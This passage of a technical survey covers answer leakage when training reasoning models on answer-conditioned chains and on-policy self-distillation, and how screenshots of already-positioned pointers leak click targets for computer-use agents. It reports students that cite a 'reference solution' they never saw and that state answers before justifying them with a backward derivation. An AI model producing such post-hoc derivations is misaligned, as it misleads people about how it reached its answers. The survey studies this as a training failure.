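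To find out whether the early answers did the damage, the researchers divided the answer-conditioned chains into 438 that state the answer early and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each group. An early answer may simply mean that the problem is easy, so they also trained students on the answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

| Answer-conditioned chain | Problems | Student trained on answer-blind chains | Student trained on answer-conditioned chains | Loss |
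|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer early | 438 | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| States the answer later or never | 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The early chains did 21.2 points more damage than the late ones in this run, and 16.9 points more on average over three runs. The late chains still did some harm, so discarding the early ones only partly fixes the problem.

In a further test, the researchers deleted from each early chain the one line where the answer first appears. The median deletion was 302 characters, about 1.4% of a chain. The student trained on the shortened chains scored 88.8, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points. This is strong evidence that the line matters, but the size of the recovery is uncertain because the starting score of 64.2 was the lowest of three runs (the others were 66.0 and 71.8). The researchers also report no control in which they deleted a different line of the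 same length.

However, stating the answer early does not by itself harm the student. On the 438 problems in the first row, 48.9% of the answer-blind chains also state the answer early, slightly more than in the full answer-conditioned set, yet the student trained on them scored 94.0. This is probably because a writer who hasn't seen the answer can state it early only after a short calculation or on an easy problem, so the student can learn from the text what justified it. In many answer-conditioned chains, nothing before the answer justifies it, and the student learns to write an answer before it has grounds for one.

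### Early guesses and unfinished solutions

The students' own solutions show some of the same habit. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains stated its final answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student and 38.7% for the untrained model. On the 387 problems that all three solved, the gap between the two students was still 9.4 points. But the answer-conditioned student also wrote longer solutions, so the first 20% of a solution covered more text. When Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters as the cutoff instead, the gap on these problems shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

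The student's mistakes fit Ortega and colleagues' analysis of self-delusion better. The student stated its final answer early in 74.2% of its wrong solutions but only 44.7% of its correct ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because hard problems may lead any model to guess early, and there is no matching figure for the answer-blind student.

The student also often failed to finish. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per problem, it gave no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Students trained only on the early chains gave no usable answer on 15.4%. Wrong answers account for the rest of the drop in score. On problems that both students answered, the student trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 9.5 points lower than the answer-blind student.

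The answer-conditioned chains were the shorter ones in training, but the student trained on them wrote longer solutions in the test, about 17,900 characters each compared with 13,900 for the other student. Lee and colleagues say that the student trained on answer-conditioned chains never learned to derive an unknown answer. That can't be quite right for Qwen3-8B, which could do so before training. The new examples seem instead to have disrupted a working procedure, leaving the student to search for a long time without settling on an answer.

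### Seeing the answer and being asked to reach it

The answer-conditioned prompt contains the answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer and changing the request.

| Request, with the answer in view | MATH-500 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that reaches the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
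| Neutral, "final-check" version | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral, "out-of-band" version | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from the request. The researchers trained the two neutral students with a memory-saving technique, and an answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2 in its single run, so the harm from merely seeing the answer may be closer to two points than one.

A more serious limit is that Qwen3-8B had also solved all 935 problems without help. Under a neutral prompt, it could solve them again in its usual way and make little use of the answer. Pipelines like STaR show the answer on problems the model has failed, and asking the model to derive the answer first does not give it the ability it lacks. The finding that seeing the answer is nearly harmless therefore applies only to problems that the model writing the examples can solve anyway.

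It is also odd that the explicit instruction to derive first cost more than a neutral prompt. Peng and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They had models write reasoning for existing pairs of questions and answers, and measured how strongly the answer steered the writing. At each token they compared the writer's uncertainty with and without the answer:

steering = H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far),

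where H is entropy, and they averaged this over the chain. Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the number of words that the chain shared with the answer, from 41.9 to 40.2 on a normalised scale. But it raised the steering measure from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer in order to avoid stating it, much as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. The measurement supports the claim that the answer had more influence. The psychological comparison is only an analogy.

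In their training experiments, this instruction hardly helped. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME 2025 before training. It scored 33.3 after training on chains from a prompt that only asked for reasoning connecting the question and answer, and 35.0 when the prompt also told the writer to hold the answer back. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a similar instruction recovered nearly 12 of the 16 points lost.

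The two studies differ in ways that could account for this. Peng and colleagues used 100,000 questions from users of a chatbot comparison site, and few of the questions resembled competition mathematics. The "answer" was a complete written response, which gives a writer far more to copy than a number does, and a different, much larger model wrote the chains. Peng and colleagues trained no answer-blind student for the AIME comparison, so the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 combines the effect of the answer with these other changes. The result is a reason not to rely on a derive-first instruction, but it does not replicate the 935-problem experiment.

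### Rescuing the problems a model fails

Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's way of using the answer. They trained one student only on correct chains written without seeing the answer, and another on those same chains plus chains written with the answer as a hint for the problems the model had failed.

| Model | Score before training | Answer-conditioned share of the larger set | Answer-blind chains only | With rescued problems |
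|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 45.8% | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 27.6% | 92.2 | 90.7 |

Rescuing the failed problems with hinted chains lowered the students' scores by 4.0 and 1.5 points compared with leaving them out (the second figure is an average of two runs). These drops are smaller than the share of hinted chains would suggest, perhaps because the students also learned something new from the rescued problems. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the hint from that of the harder material, because the failed problems have no correct chains written without the hint.

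The second row also suggests why developers might miss the problem. The DeepSeek model improved by 11 points even with the rescued chains, so anyone who compared it only with its earlier version would have judged the method a success.

These results are compatible with the gains that STaR reported on CommonsenseQA. There, only about a tenth of the training examples were written with hints, the test was multiple choice, and GPT-J had much left to learn. Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 had almost no room to rise but could fall a long way.

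The size of the loss varies widely between models. Lee and colleagues compared eight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and ran each condition only once for six of them. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B's chains, the loss in three runs was 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B it was 1.2 points, but answer-blind training had already lowered that model's score from 77.8 to 65.8, so something else in the training recipe was lowering its score. The researchers discarded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students scored below 5%. The direction of the effect is well supported for models of this size, but there is no good estimate for much larger ones.

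The simplest remedy is to generate every chain without showing the model the answer, then filter for correctness as before. Some problems then remain unsolved. Toshniwal and colleagues sampled 224 solutions for each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and still had no correct solution for about a fifth of them. Zelikman and colleagues had tried more random sampling as an alternative to hints and found that it made GPT-J worse, because more chains reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Singh and colleagues later used random sampling successfully with the larger PaLM 2 models, which suggests that bad reasoning becomes less of a problem as the model writing the chains improves.

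### Using a solution without copying it

Some developers show the model the solution but make it harder to copy. Toshniwal and colleagues replaced the calculated numbers in each reference solution with letters. In the bookshop problem, "9 × 7 = 63" becomes "M × 7 = N", so the model can follow the plan but has to do the arithmetic. This raised the share of MATH training problems with at least one correct solution from 80.1% to 85.9%. *Hide to Guide* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning for programming by removing the code from an expert's hint and leaving the outline of the procedure.

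Peng and colleagues use an outline too. The writer first produces a skeleton of steps, such as "calculate the ratio", with labels like plan, infer and backtrack. The skeleton contains no values. The writer then writes the full chain from it. The answer stays in the prompt, yet the steering measure fell from 47.5 to 33.3. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, students trained on 16,000 of these chains scored 48.2. Students trained on single attempts written without the answer scored 45.2, and those trained on the best of three such attempts scored 46.7. When the researchers first trained the writer to produce skeletons reliably, the students' score rose to 55.1. On AIME 2025, however, the students from this better version scored 44.2, compared with 70.0 for the model before training on the chains.

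The most prominent result in favour of showing the solution comes from the company Sakana AI. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters to explain solutions it had been given. Its reward has two parts:

reward = how well the student predicts the solution after reading the explanation − 3 × KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over the explanation's tokens.

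For the KL term, the teacher is given the question and the solution, while the student is given only the question and the explanation so far. Suppose the teacher's explanation of the bookshop problem opens with "75", a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.95 and the student 0.01. If all other tokens are grouped as one alternative, the divergence is about 4.2. If the explanation includes the sum 63 + 12 before "75", the student may give "75" a probability of 0.9, and the divergence drops to about 0.02. The reward therefore penalises the teacher for writing an answer before the student could have worked it out. A small extra penalty for the worst single token ensures that one unexplained jump still affects the reward in a long explanation.

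Students with 7 billion parameters trained on these explanations averaged 49.5 over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Students trained on edited chains by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had not seen the solutions, averaged 46.6, and untrained students averaged 39.2. When Cetin and colleagues removed the KL term, the teacher learned only to repeat the solution, and its students averaged 34.1, lower than the untrained students.

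This shows that a model can see the solution and still write good training examples. But the comparison is with a different teacher, not with the same teacher working without the solution, so it doesn't show that seeing the solution helped. The margin over DeepSeek-R1's chains is also small on two of the three tests, at one problem out of 30 on AIME and 0.8 points on MATH-500. Most of the difference comes from GPQA-Diamond.

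Developers may be able to benefit from the reward without reinforcement learning. Cetin and colleagues used the version of their teacher from before the reinforcement learning stage to write 16 explanations for each problem, then ranked the explanations by the reward. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better (a correlation of 0.89 across the 16 ranks), and the top-ranked set alone gave 90% of the improvement from DeepSeek-R1's chains.

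## Self-distillation from a teacher that sees the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes the text itself, and the solution affects only the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token. The text therefore has no line copied from the solution that a developer could find and delete, as there can be when a model writes explanations from a solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method for mathematical reasoning. It compares the method to a pupil who gets a problem wrong, studies the worked solution and finds the step where the reasoning failed.

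### One training step

In the bookshop problem, the answer is $75. The student is given only the problem and generates one response of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training. Its prompt contains the problem, the reference solution and a request to solve the problem in its own way, but it generates no text. Instead, the training program runs the student's response through the teacher. At each position, the program records the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every token in the vocabulary, and computes the KL divergence from teacher to student. It then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over the response.

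Zhao and colleagues noticed that words of style contributed far more to the divergence than mathematical ones. They therefore capped the contribution of each vocabulary entry:

loss at one position = Σ min( T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ), τ ),

where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities and later studies usually set τ to 0.05.

The cap also limits leakage, at least in the formula. Suppose the teacher gives "75" a probability of 0.95 at the start of the response and the student gives it 0.01. The term for "75" is 0.95 · ln(95), about 4.3. That is far above the cap, so a small change in the student's probability does not change the capped value, and training does not push the student towards "75". Without the cap, the gradient on that token's score would have a size of 0.94, nearly the largest possible. The cap thus removes the training signal for many of the tokens on which the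 solution makes the most difference, so experiments with and without it may find different amounts of leakage.

The early results were good. Robert and Qader quote a rise from 36.7 to 43.9 on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-1.7B within 50 steps. The 43.9 comes from the best checkpoint, and the model ended training at 41.1. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

Zhao and colleagues compared their self-distillation method with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to a problem, checks the final answers, and makes every token of the better responses more likely. If the responses are all right or all wrong, they provide no training signal, which happened in more than half of the batches within 100 steps. Self-distillation gets a training signal from every response and did better at the same number of steps.

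Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) confirmed part of this with matched data in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. After 50 steps, self-distillation had raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 34.0 to 38.0 using 0.66 GPU-hours, while GRPO had raised it to 37.1 using 114. The larger Qwen3-8B fell from 64.1 to 60.8 with self-distillation and to 63.4 with GRPO. Self-distillation used less compute because its responses were short. In another measurement, cited by Robert and Qader and made at an equalised budget, a step of self-distillation took almost twice as long as a step of GRPO.

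### Students that cite a solution they cannot see

Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, mentioned a "reference solution" it had not been shown. In one response, it worked out an answer and then wrote that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". Such mentions kept increasing for 100 steps, while accuracy peaked at 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting level, whereas in ordinary on-policy distillation it kept falling. The mutual-information identity predicts this plateau.

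Leakage also depended on how much of the teacher's distribution reached the student. Keeping only the teacher's most probable token, which the solution largely determines, caused the most leakage. Keeping only the student's own most probable token caused the least, but leakage still rose.

In their results table, the self-distilled model still averages 52.5 over five benchmarks, one point above the untrained model. Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, found that smaller models from the same family got worse. After 50 steps on geometry problems, the average fell from 39.7 to 35.0 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 58.4 to 56.2 for one with 4 billion.

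In *DAPD*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted a related symptom across five sizes of Qwen3: responses that assert an unsupported answer and then build a derivation as if the answer were known. These responses rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 during training, while average accuracy on three competitions fell from 59.6 to 53.2.

The two trends are consistent, but the first is much too small to explain the second. Even if each of the 24 additional responses had replaced a correct answer, accuracy would have fallen by 0.24 points instead of 6.3. Either most leakage leaves no visible sign or something else causes most of the decline.

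### Fewer second thoughts

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length before answering, from the Qwen3 and OLMo families, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. To test whether the solution was responsible, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher that either saw the solution or did not.

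| Teacher of Qwen3-1.7B | Sees the solution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student | Yes | 30.8 |

Showing the larger teacher the solution turned a gain of 2.0 points into a loss of 2.2. Every row used training responses of at most 4,096 tokens, so a shortage of long examples cannot explain the difference between the two Qwen3-8B rows.

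The harm appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem, the self-distilled students matched or beat the original models. With 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, the students matched the originals or did worse, and their responses were much shorter. When Kaur and colleagues had the teacher write responses with the solution in view, those were also short, but the teacher still solved the problems. Seeing the solution let the teacher be brief and still be correct, while the student learned to be brief without having the solution.

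Kaur and colleagues then looked at individual tokens. They call a position a fork if the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25, so that several continuations remain plausible. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the median share of forks fell from 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher was given a full solution. With an instruction-tuned model that does not reason before answering, the median stayed at about 6%.

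A teacher that sees the solution assigns lower probability to words that signal reconsideration. In one response that reached the correct answer, the teacher gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did (a log-probability difference of 12.7). Students trained by a Qwen3-8B teacher that saw the solution wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.8 when the teacher did not see it and 3.9 before training.

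The five self-distilled models changed less. Checking words became 17% rarer per token, hedging words 4% and backtracking words 2%. Much of the lost hesitation therefore comes from responses that stop sooner. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) had earlier traced the same kind of harm to suppressed expressions of uncertainty. According to Kaur and colleagues' summary, giving the teacher richer information made responses shorter and more confident, which could help on a narrow set of familiar problems but hurt on unfamiliar mathematics.

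Losing these words may itself make a model reason worse, or they may just disappear along with something more important. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this without any leaked answers. The researchers told each of five models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 problems that it still solved, and fine-tuned it on those solutions. Every training example was correct, as with answer-conditioned chains, but scores on AIME 2024 fell for all five models. The strongest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, dropped from 80.0 (24 problems) to 43.3 (13 problems).

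That comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the drop. In Lee and colleagues' study, answer-blind training alone lowered the score of another DeepSeek distillation by 12 points. Zhang and colleagues provide evidence against the word-level explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, every kind of reference they tried made the teacher disfavour words such as "wait" and "check", both in the setting where students improved and in the one where they got worse. Relaxing the loss at those words left the students using them about as often as before. Kaur and colleagues say they have found a pattern that accompanies the loss of accuracy but have not established its cause.

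*Purified OPSD* (2026) (OPSD is the usual abbreviation for on-policy self-distillation) tries to separate useful guidance from shortcuts with a version of pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly two particular outcomes go together. For each token v it compares the teacher's probability with and without the question, keeping the reference solution in view both times:

score(v) = log p(v | question, reference, text so far) − log p(v | reference, text so far).

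Suppose the teacher gives "75" a probability of 0.95 with the question and 0.90 without it. The score is 0.05, because the reference alone was enough to produce the answer. If adding the question raises the probability of "books" from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is 1.1, and the method treats it as guidance the student can use, since the student also has the question.

This test may also give good steps a low score, because a worked solution usually repeats much of the problem. For example, the step "9 × 7 = 63" is easy to predict from the solution alone.

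### Taking the solution away

In Zhao and colleagues' original setting, the student answered directly while the teacher scored it in thinking mode. The teacher therefore had two advantages, and only one of them was the solution. Li and colleagues separated the two by varying the modes. These are averages over three Qwen3 models, all with a teacher that saw the full solution:

| Student in training | Teacher | Mode in the test | Before | After |
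|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Thinking | Direct | 15.8 | 19.6 |
| Direct | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| Direct | Direct | Direct | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| Thinking | Thinking | Thinking | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| Thinking | Direct | Thinking | 53.5 | 36.6 |

Students improved only when a thinking teacher scored direct responses. When Li and colleagues withheld the solution from the teacher in the second row, the score after training was 55.4 instead of 56.2, so 1.9 of the 2.7 points gained did not depend on the solution. The teacher's mode also affected how often students hesitated. "Wait" appeared in 32% of Qwen3-4B's direct responses before training, 47% after training with a thinking teacher, and 18% after training with a direct teacher.

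With the modes matched, Li and colleagues replaced the correct solution with a solution to an unrelated problem. With training responses of up to 1,024 tokens, the five models averaged 48.6 with the correct solution and 48.5 with the unrelated one, both about a point below the untrained models. With responses of up to 256 tokens, the correct solution gave a somewhat higher average, 50.5 against 48.9. In a separate test on problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9 when its teacher saw the right answer and 42.2 when it saw a wrong one. The study mostly used a single training run per setting, so the similarity across settings is more informative than these small differences, which may not mean anything.

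*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explains how a useless solution could have an effect. Any worked solution in the prompt, even one for a different problem, changes the teacher's notation, style and readiness to finish. The student could pick up the phrase "the reference solution" in the same way, so repeating it doesn't necessarily mean the student has learned the answer.

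In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and tested its direct responses on four benchmarks.

| Teacher's mode | Reference solution | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.6 |
| Direct | Correct | 59.5 |
| Direct | From another problem | 67.6 |
| Thinking | Correct | 59.4 |
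| Thinking | None | 60.3 |

The 32-point gain from the wrong solution must have come from ability Qwen3-8B already had, not from new knowledge about the problems. The model averaged 19 on the three competitions in this set when it responded directly, while Kaur and colleagues measured an average of 63.5 in thinking mode on tests with the same names. Training seems to have brought the longer reasoning of thinking mode into the direct responses.

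The direct-teacher rows are harder to explain, since teacher and student were in the same mode and Li and colleagues found no gain in that case. The cap may be part of the explanation. Shrestha and Tessier set it to one ten-millionth for these students, and under the formula above, almost every token that the solution makes more likely then exceeds it. Only the tokens to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does remain active, and reducing the loss from those terms raises the student's probability for them. The student could then have moved away from its informed teacher, towards hesitation and longer reasoning. This follows from the formula but is only a possible explanation of the scores. Shrestha and Tessier also used a higher repetition penalty when testing these students than when testing those with a thinking teacher, so the safest comparison is between the two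 direct-teacher rows.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested what the teacher can do with a solution. For each Qwen3 model, they collected problems it had failed in all 12 attempts. On 35 such problems, Qwen3-8B scored 0% in new attempts without the solution and 58.6% with it. With the solution, it could also recover from a student's mistake in 88.5% of cases, compared with 63.0% without it. Some of the improvement came from copying. Across three model sizes, a third of the confirmed improvements on the hard problems closely reproduced the solution.

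The same teachers were poor at finding mistakes. Even when they could see the correct solution, they noticed the error in a flawed partial solution only 13% to 26% of the time. Qiu and Agarwal also used the teacher's probabilities to choose between continuations of a flawed attempt. This clearly improved the outcome for Qwen3-1.7B but not for the two larger models. Zhao and colleagues had reasoned that checking is easier than solving, so a model that sees the solution should be able to correct the same model working without it. But these teachers seem to have used the solution to solve the problem again, without diagnosing what had gone wrong.

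Students that answered directly scored higher after training with a thinking teacher that saw only the problem than with one that also saw the solution. The gap was 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion one. For the 1.7-billion one it was 1.4, which may be chance. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training without a reference beat training with a full reasoning trace by 10.8 points. The students trained without a reference wrote longer responses, and they did worse than the others when the researchers graded only the first 4,000 tokens. A teacher that sees the solution apparently passes on less of the thinking mode because it needs to think less.

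Giving the teacher the solution does sometimes help. After 50 steps, SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, had gained 2.0 points more with a full trace than without one. By step 100, all its students scored below the starting model, but those trained with the trace had lost less. In Qwen3-1.7B, a polished solution added 1.3 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the comparison of six kinds of reference.

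These controls show that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that the student learned from the solution. But they do not explain why, with Kaur and colleagues' larger teacher, adding the solution turned a gain into a loss. Li and colleagues also report a failure that has little to do with leaked answers. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on worked reasoning, which brought its score to 34.7. When they then applied self-distillation, the score fell to 2.0, and only 3.4% of responses still presented the answer in the required format.

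### Letting rewards set the direction

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, RLSD (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and self-distillation), uses the informed teacher only to decide how strongly to change each token. GRPO first determines whether the response was better or worse than the others for that problem, and so whether its tokens should become more or less likely. The weight of each token is then

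weight = T(v) / S(v) for a better response, or S(v) / T(v) for a worse one,

limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. In a correct solution to the bookshop problem, the token "63" might get a weight of 1.2 because knowing the answer makes it more plausible, while a filler phrase stays at 1. If the response is wrong, no amount of approval from the teacher can make its tokens more likely.

RLSD averaged 56.2 on the five image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 53.9 for GRPO. But the teacher had very little influence. Training starts with an equal mix of the teacher-based token weights and GRPO's uniform ones, so the teacher can change a token's update by at most 10%. The teacher's share then falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. This makes leakage unlikely, but it also makes the 2.3-point gain surprising.

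Heakl and colleagues found a smaller benefit from RLSD, which was about level with GRPO on their 2-billion-parameter model and one point ahead on the 4-billion one. They object that RLSD cannot distinguish a decisive step from a phrase that would be equally likely given any answer. Their method, CEPO, replaces the student's probability in the ratio with that of a second teacher, which is given a wrong answer from a failed response. CEPO scored 43.4 and 60.6 on the two models, about two points above the best alternative on each. But its learning rate was five times higher than the stated default for the other methods, so the wrong-answer teacher may not account for all of the gain.

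### Changing what the student imitates

*DemoPSD* keeps the teacher as a model to imitate but moves the target towards the student where the two disagree:

target(v) ∝ T(v)^(1 − α) · S(v)^α,

where α grows with the divergence between the two distributions up to a fixed maximum. In the example above, the teacher gave "75" a probability of 0.95 and the student 0.01. With α at 0.5, the target is about 0.30. The student still moves towards the unexplained answer, but less far.

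On questions from four scientific fields, DemoPSD outperformed GRPO and SDPO, a variant of self-distillation, by up to 4.2% in accuracy over 16 samples. Its students also kept a wider range of possible continuations during training. The method assumes that the student and teacher disagree because the teacher has seen the solution. But a student also disagrees with its teacher when it is wrong, and DemoPSD weakens the correction in that case too.

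Wu and colleagues' remedy, DAPD (dual-anchored policy distillation), gives the student and teacher comparable information. In its central component, the student predicts its own finished response with that response already in its prompt, and training moves these predictions towards those of the teacher, which sees the reference solution. Alone, this component reduced unsupported answers late in training by 45%, and accuracy was 6.2 points higher than with ordinary self-distillation.

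Those 6.2 points bring the students to about 59.5, almost exactly their accuracy before ordinary self-distillation lowered it. The component trains the model on a prompt it will never see in use, so it may protect the model's normal behaviour mainly by changing it very little. The complete method, which did improve on the starting model, keeps the original loss, adds a link between the two kinds of prompt, and also runs the procedure with the reference and the student's response swapped.

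| Remedy | Study and model | Before training | Plain self-distillation | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSD | Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| RLSD | Heakl and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.7 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| RLSD | Heakl and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.4 | 56.2 | 58.5 |
| Purified OPSD | Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DAPD | Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 57.3 |

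(The RLSD figure for the 2-billion-parameter model is the mean of the five scores in Heakl and colleagues' results, which differs from the average printed there.)

The studies used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The rows for RLSD suggest that a method looks best in the paper that proposes it. Purified OPSD has some outside support, since Wu and colleagues found it better than the plain method, as did Qiu and Agarwal in longer training runs.

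A measure that takes less compute is to score less of the response. Li and colleagues found that the teacher and student differ most near the beginning, and that training on the first 256 tokens worked better than training on the last 256. The reasoning model MiMo-7B-RL lost 11.3 points when trained on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, but only 0.3 when trained on responses of up to 256.

### Showing the teacher less

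Other remedies change the teacher's prompt. *DemoPSD* describes PAINT as moving between prompts with partial and full solutions. According to *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), ATESD learns how much of the reference reasoning to reveal and always keeps the final answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing the teacher less of the solution is generally better. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher that saw only the final answer did less damage than one that saw a full solution. Li and colleagues found the reverse across their five models, where answer-only teachers lowered scores by 5.0 points and full-solution teachers by 1.0. The gap was only 0.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.2 for OLMo-3-7B-Think, so most of the overall difference came from the other three models. The studies also used different losses and response lengths. In Li and colleagues' study, adding a full reasoning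 trace to the solution lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.3 to 30.8, but Zhang and colleagues found no steady trend as references got longer.

Developers can also give the teacher feedback on the student's attempt instead of a solution. When SDPO is used for programming, it runs the student's code and shows the teacher the error message before the teacher scores the same code again. Robert and Qader report efficiency gains similar to those of the original method. SDPO did poorly in a comparison by Heakl and colleagues and gained little in one by Yang and colleagues. However, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher an earlier correct response, so their result does not test error messages.

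HINT-SD adds supervision aimed at particular parts of an agent's work on tasks with many steps. It reports better results with tools than reinforcement learning or distillation over the whole sequence. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) adapts the idea to financial reasoning and aims the hint at the first clause where a derivation goes wrong. Cursor uses a related method for its coding model Composer 2.5, putting a short hint in the teacher's prompt. All these methods depend on finding the error, and Qiu and Agarwal's teachers usually missed it. This is still a problem when the same model writes the hint, but not when the hint is an error message from a computer.

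### Whether the student could have worked it out

Under Robert and Qader's rule, privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it. This is hard to apply to mathematics, because a problem determines its answer, so every correct solution can in principle be reconstructed. The rule is informative only if "can reconstruct" refers to what the particular student is able to derive.

Some results support the idea that students improve on problems within their range. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode. The student could reach those solutions, though it had not been doing so in direct responses. The gains also appeared when the teacher had no reference solution, so they are weaker evidence that seeing the solution helps.

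The rule doesn't guarantee safety. Qwen3-4B solved 59% of Kaur and colleagues' competition problems before training, so it could often have found the answer itself, but it still got worse. Its teacher saw the solution and could skip the search, the doubtful steps and the final check. The informed teacher in Weihs and colleagues' lighthouse example likewise never shows how to search.

A better rule would test whether the student could justify each token from the problem and the text written so far. For example, it could justify "75" after "63 + 12 =" but not at the start of the response. Cetin and colleagues' reward for written explanations comes close to this test, and the disagreement measure in DemoPSD does something similar for self-distillation. But both use the student's current probabilities, which are low both for steps it hasn't learned yet and for steps it could never justify without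 the solution.

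## Cases from screenshots, medical records and teacher output

Developers who show a teacher the solution do so knowingly. In some other datasets, the answer is recorded unintentionally, because the camera or database that stores a decision also stores its first effects.

### The pointer is already on the button

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by looking at the screen and then clicking or typing. Developers often train one by behavioural cloning on recordings of people at work, where each example pairs a screenshot with an action such as a click at certain coordinates. A screenshot taken at the moment of the click, which is the obvious one to use, shows where to click because the person has already moved the pointer onto the button.

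This trace is easy to learn. *NeuralOS* (2025), a paper on a model that generates the screens of a simulated operating system, trained a network to locate the pointer in a screenshot with an average error of less than one pixel. When an agent is in use, the pointer sits wherever the agent's last action left it. An agent that had learned to click at the pointer would therefore click the same spot again, much as the copier at the traffic light keeps braking.

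Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *OpenCUA* that predicting a click is trivial if the screenshot shows the pointer already on the button. For each click, they go back to when the person began moving the mouse, then search further back for the last visually distinct frame.

Later datasets use other rules. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, take the frame halfway between one action and the next, so for clicks at 10 and 14 seconds they use the screen at 12 seconds. They say this ensures that the pointer has not yet arrived, but that depends on the person. Someone who moves to the button at once and then reads the dialog box for three seconds will have the pointer on the target at the halfway point. (Where the log lists a separate mouse movement before the click, they use the frame for the movement instead, which lowers this risk.)

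In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) turn public tutorial videos into training examples. For each action, they look for the latest earlier frame in which the layout is the same, the target is fully visible and the pointer does not overlap it. If no such frame exists, they keep the default frame and flag the step. To exclude videos whose makers drew boxes or arrows around the buttons, they also discard any video in which coloured outlines appear in at least a quarter of 16 sampled frames, or in which typical highlighting colours cover more than 15% of the picture on average.

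None of these studies measured the effect of using the earlier frame. Nayak and colleagues used theirs for testing, where a visible pointer would inflate the score. The 32-billion-parameter OpenCUA model clicked within 50 pixels of the right place in 37.7% of cases, but they did not repeat the test with frames from the moment of the click. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on about 350,000 examples and raised its accuracy at locating items on the screen from 50.3% to 57.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software. That gain is for the whole pipeline. On another benchmark, AgentNetBench, the score for clicks fell from 75.0% to 73.4%. Measuring the effect of the earlier frame would only require training two students on the same recordings, one with each kind of frame.

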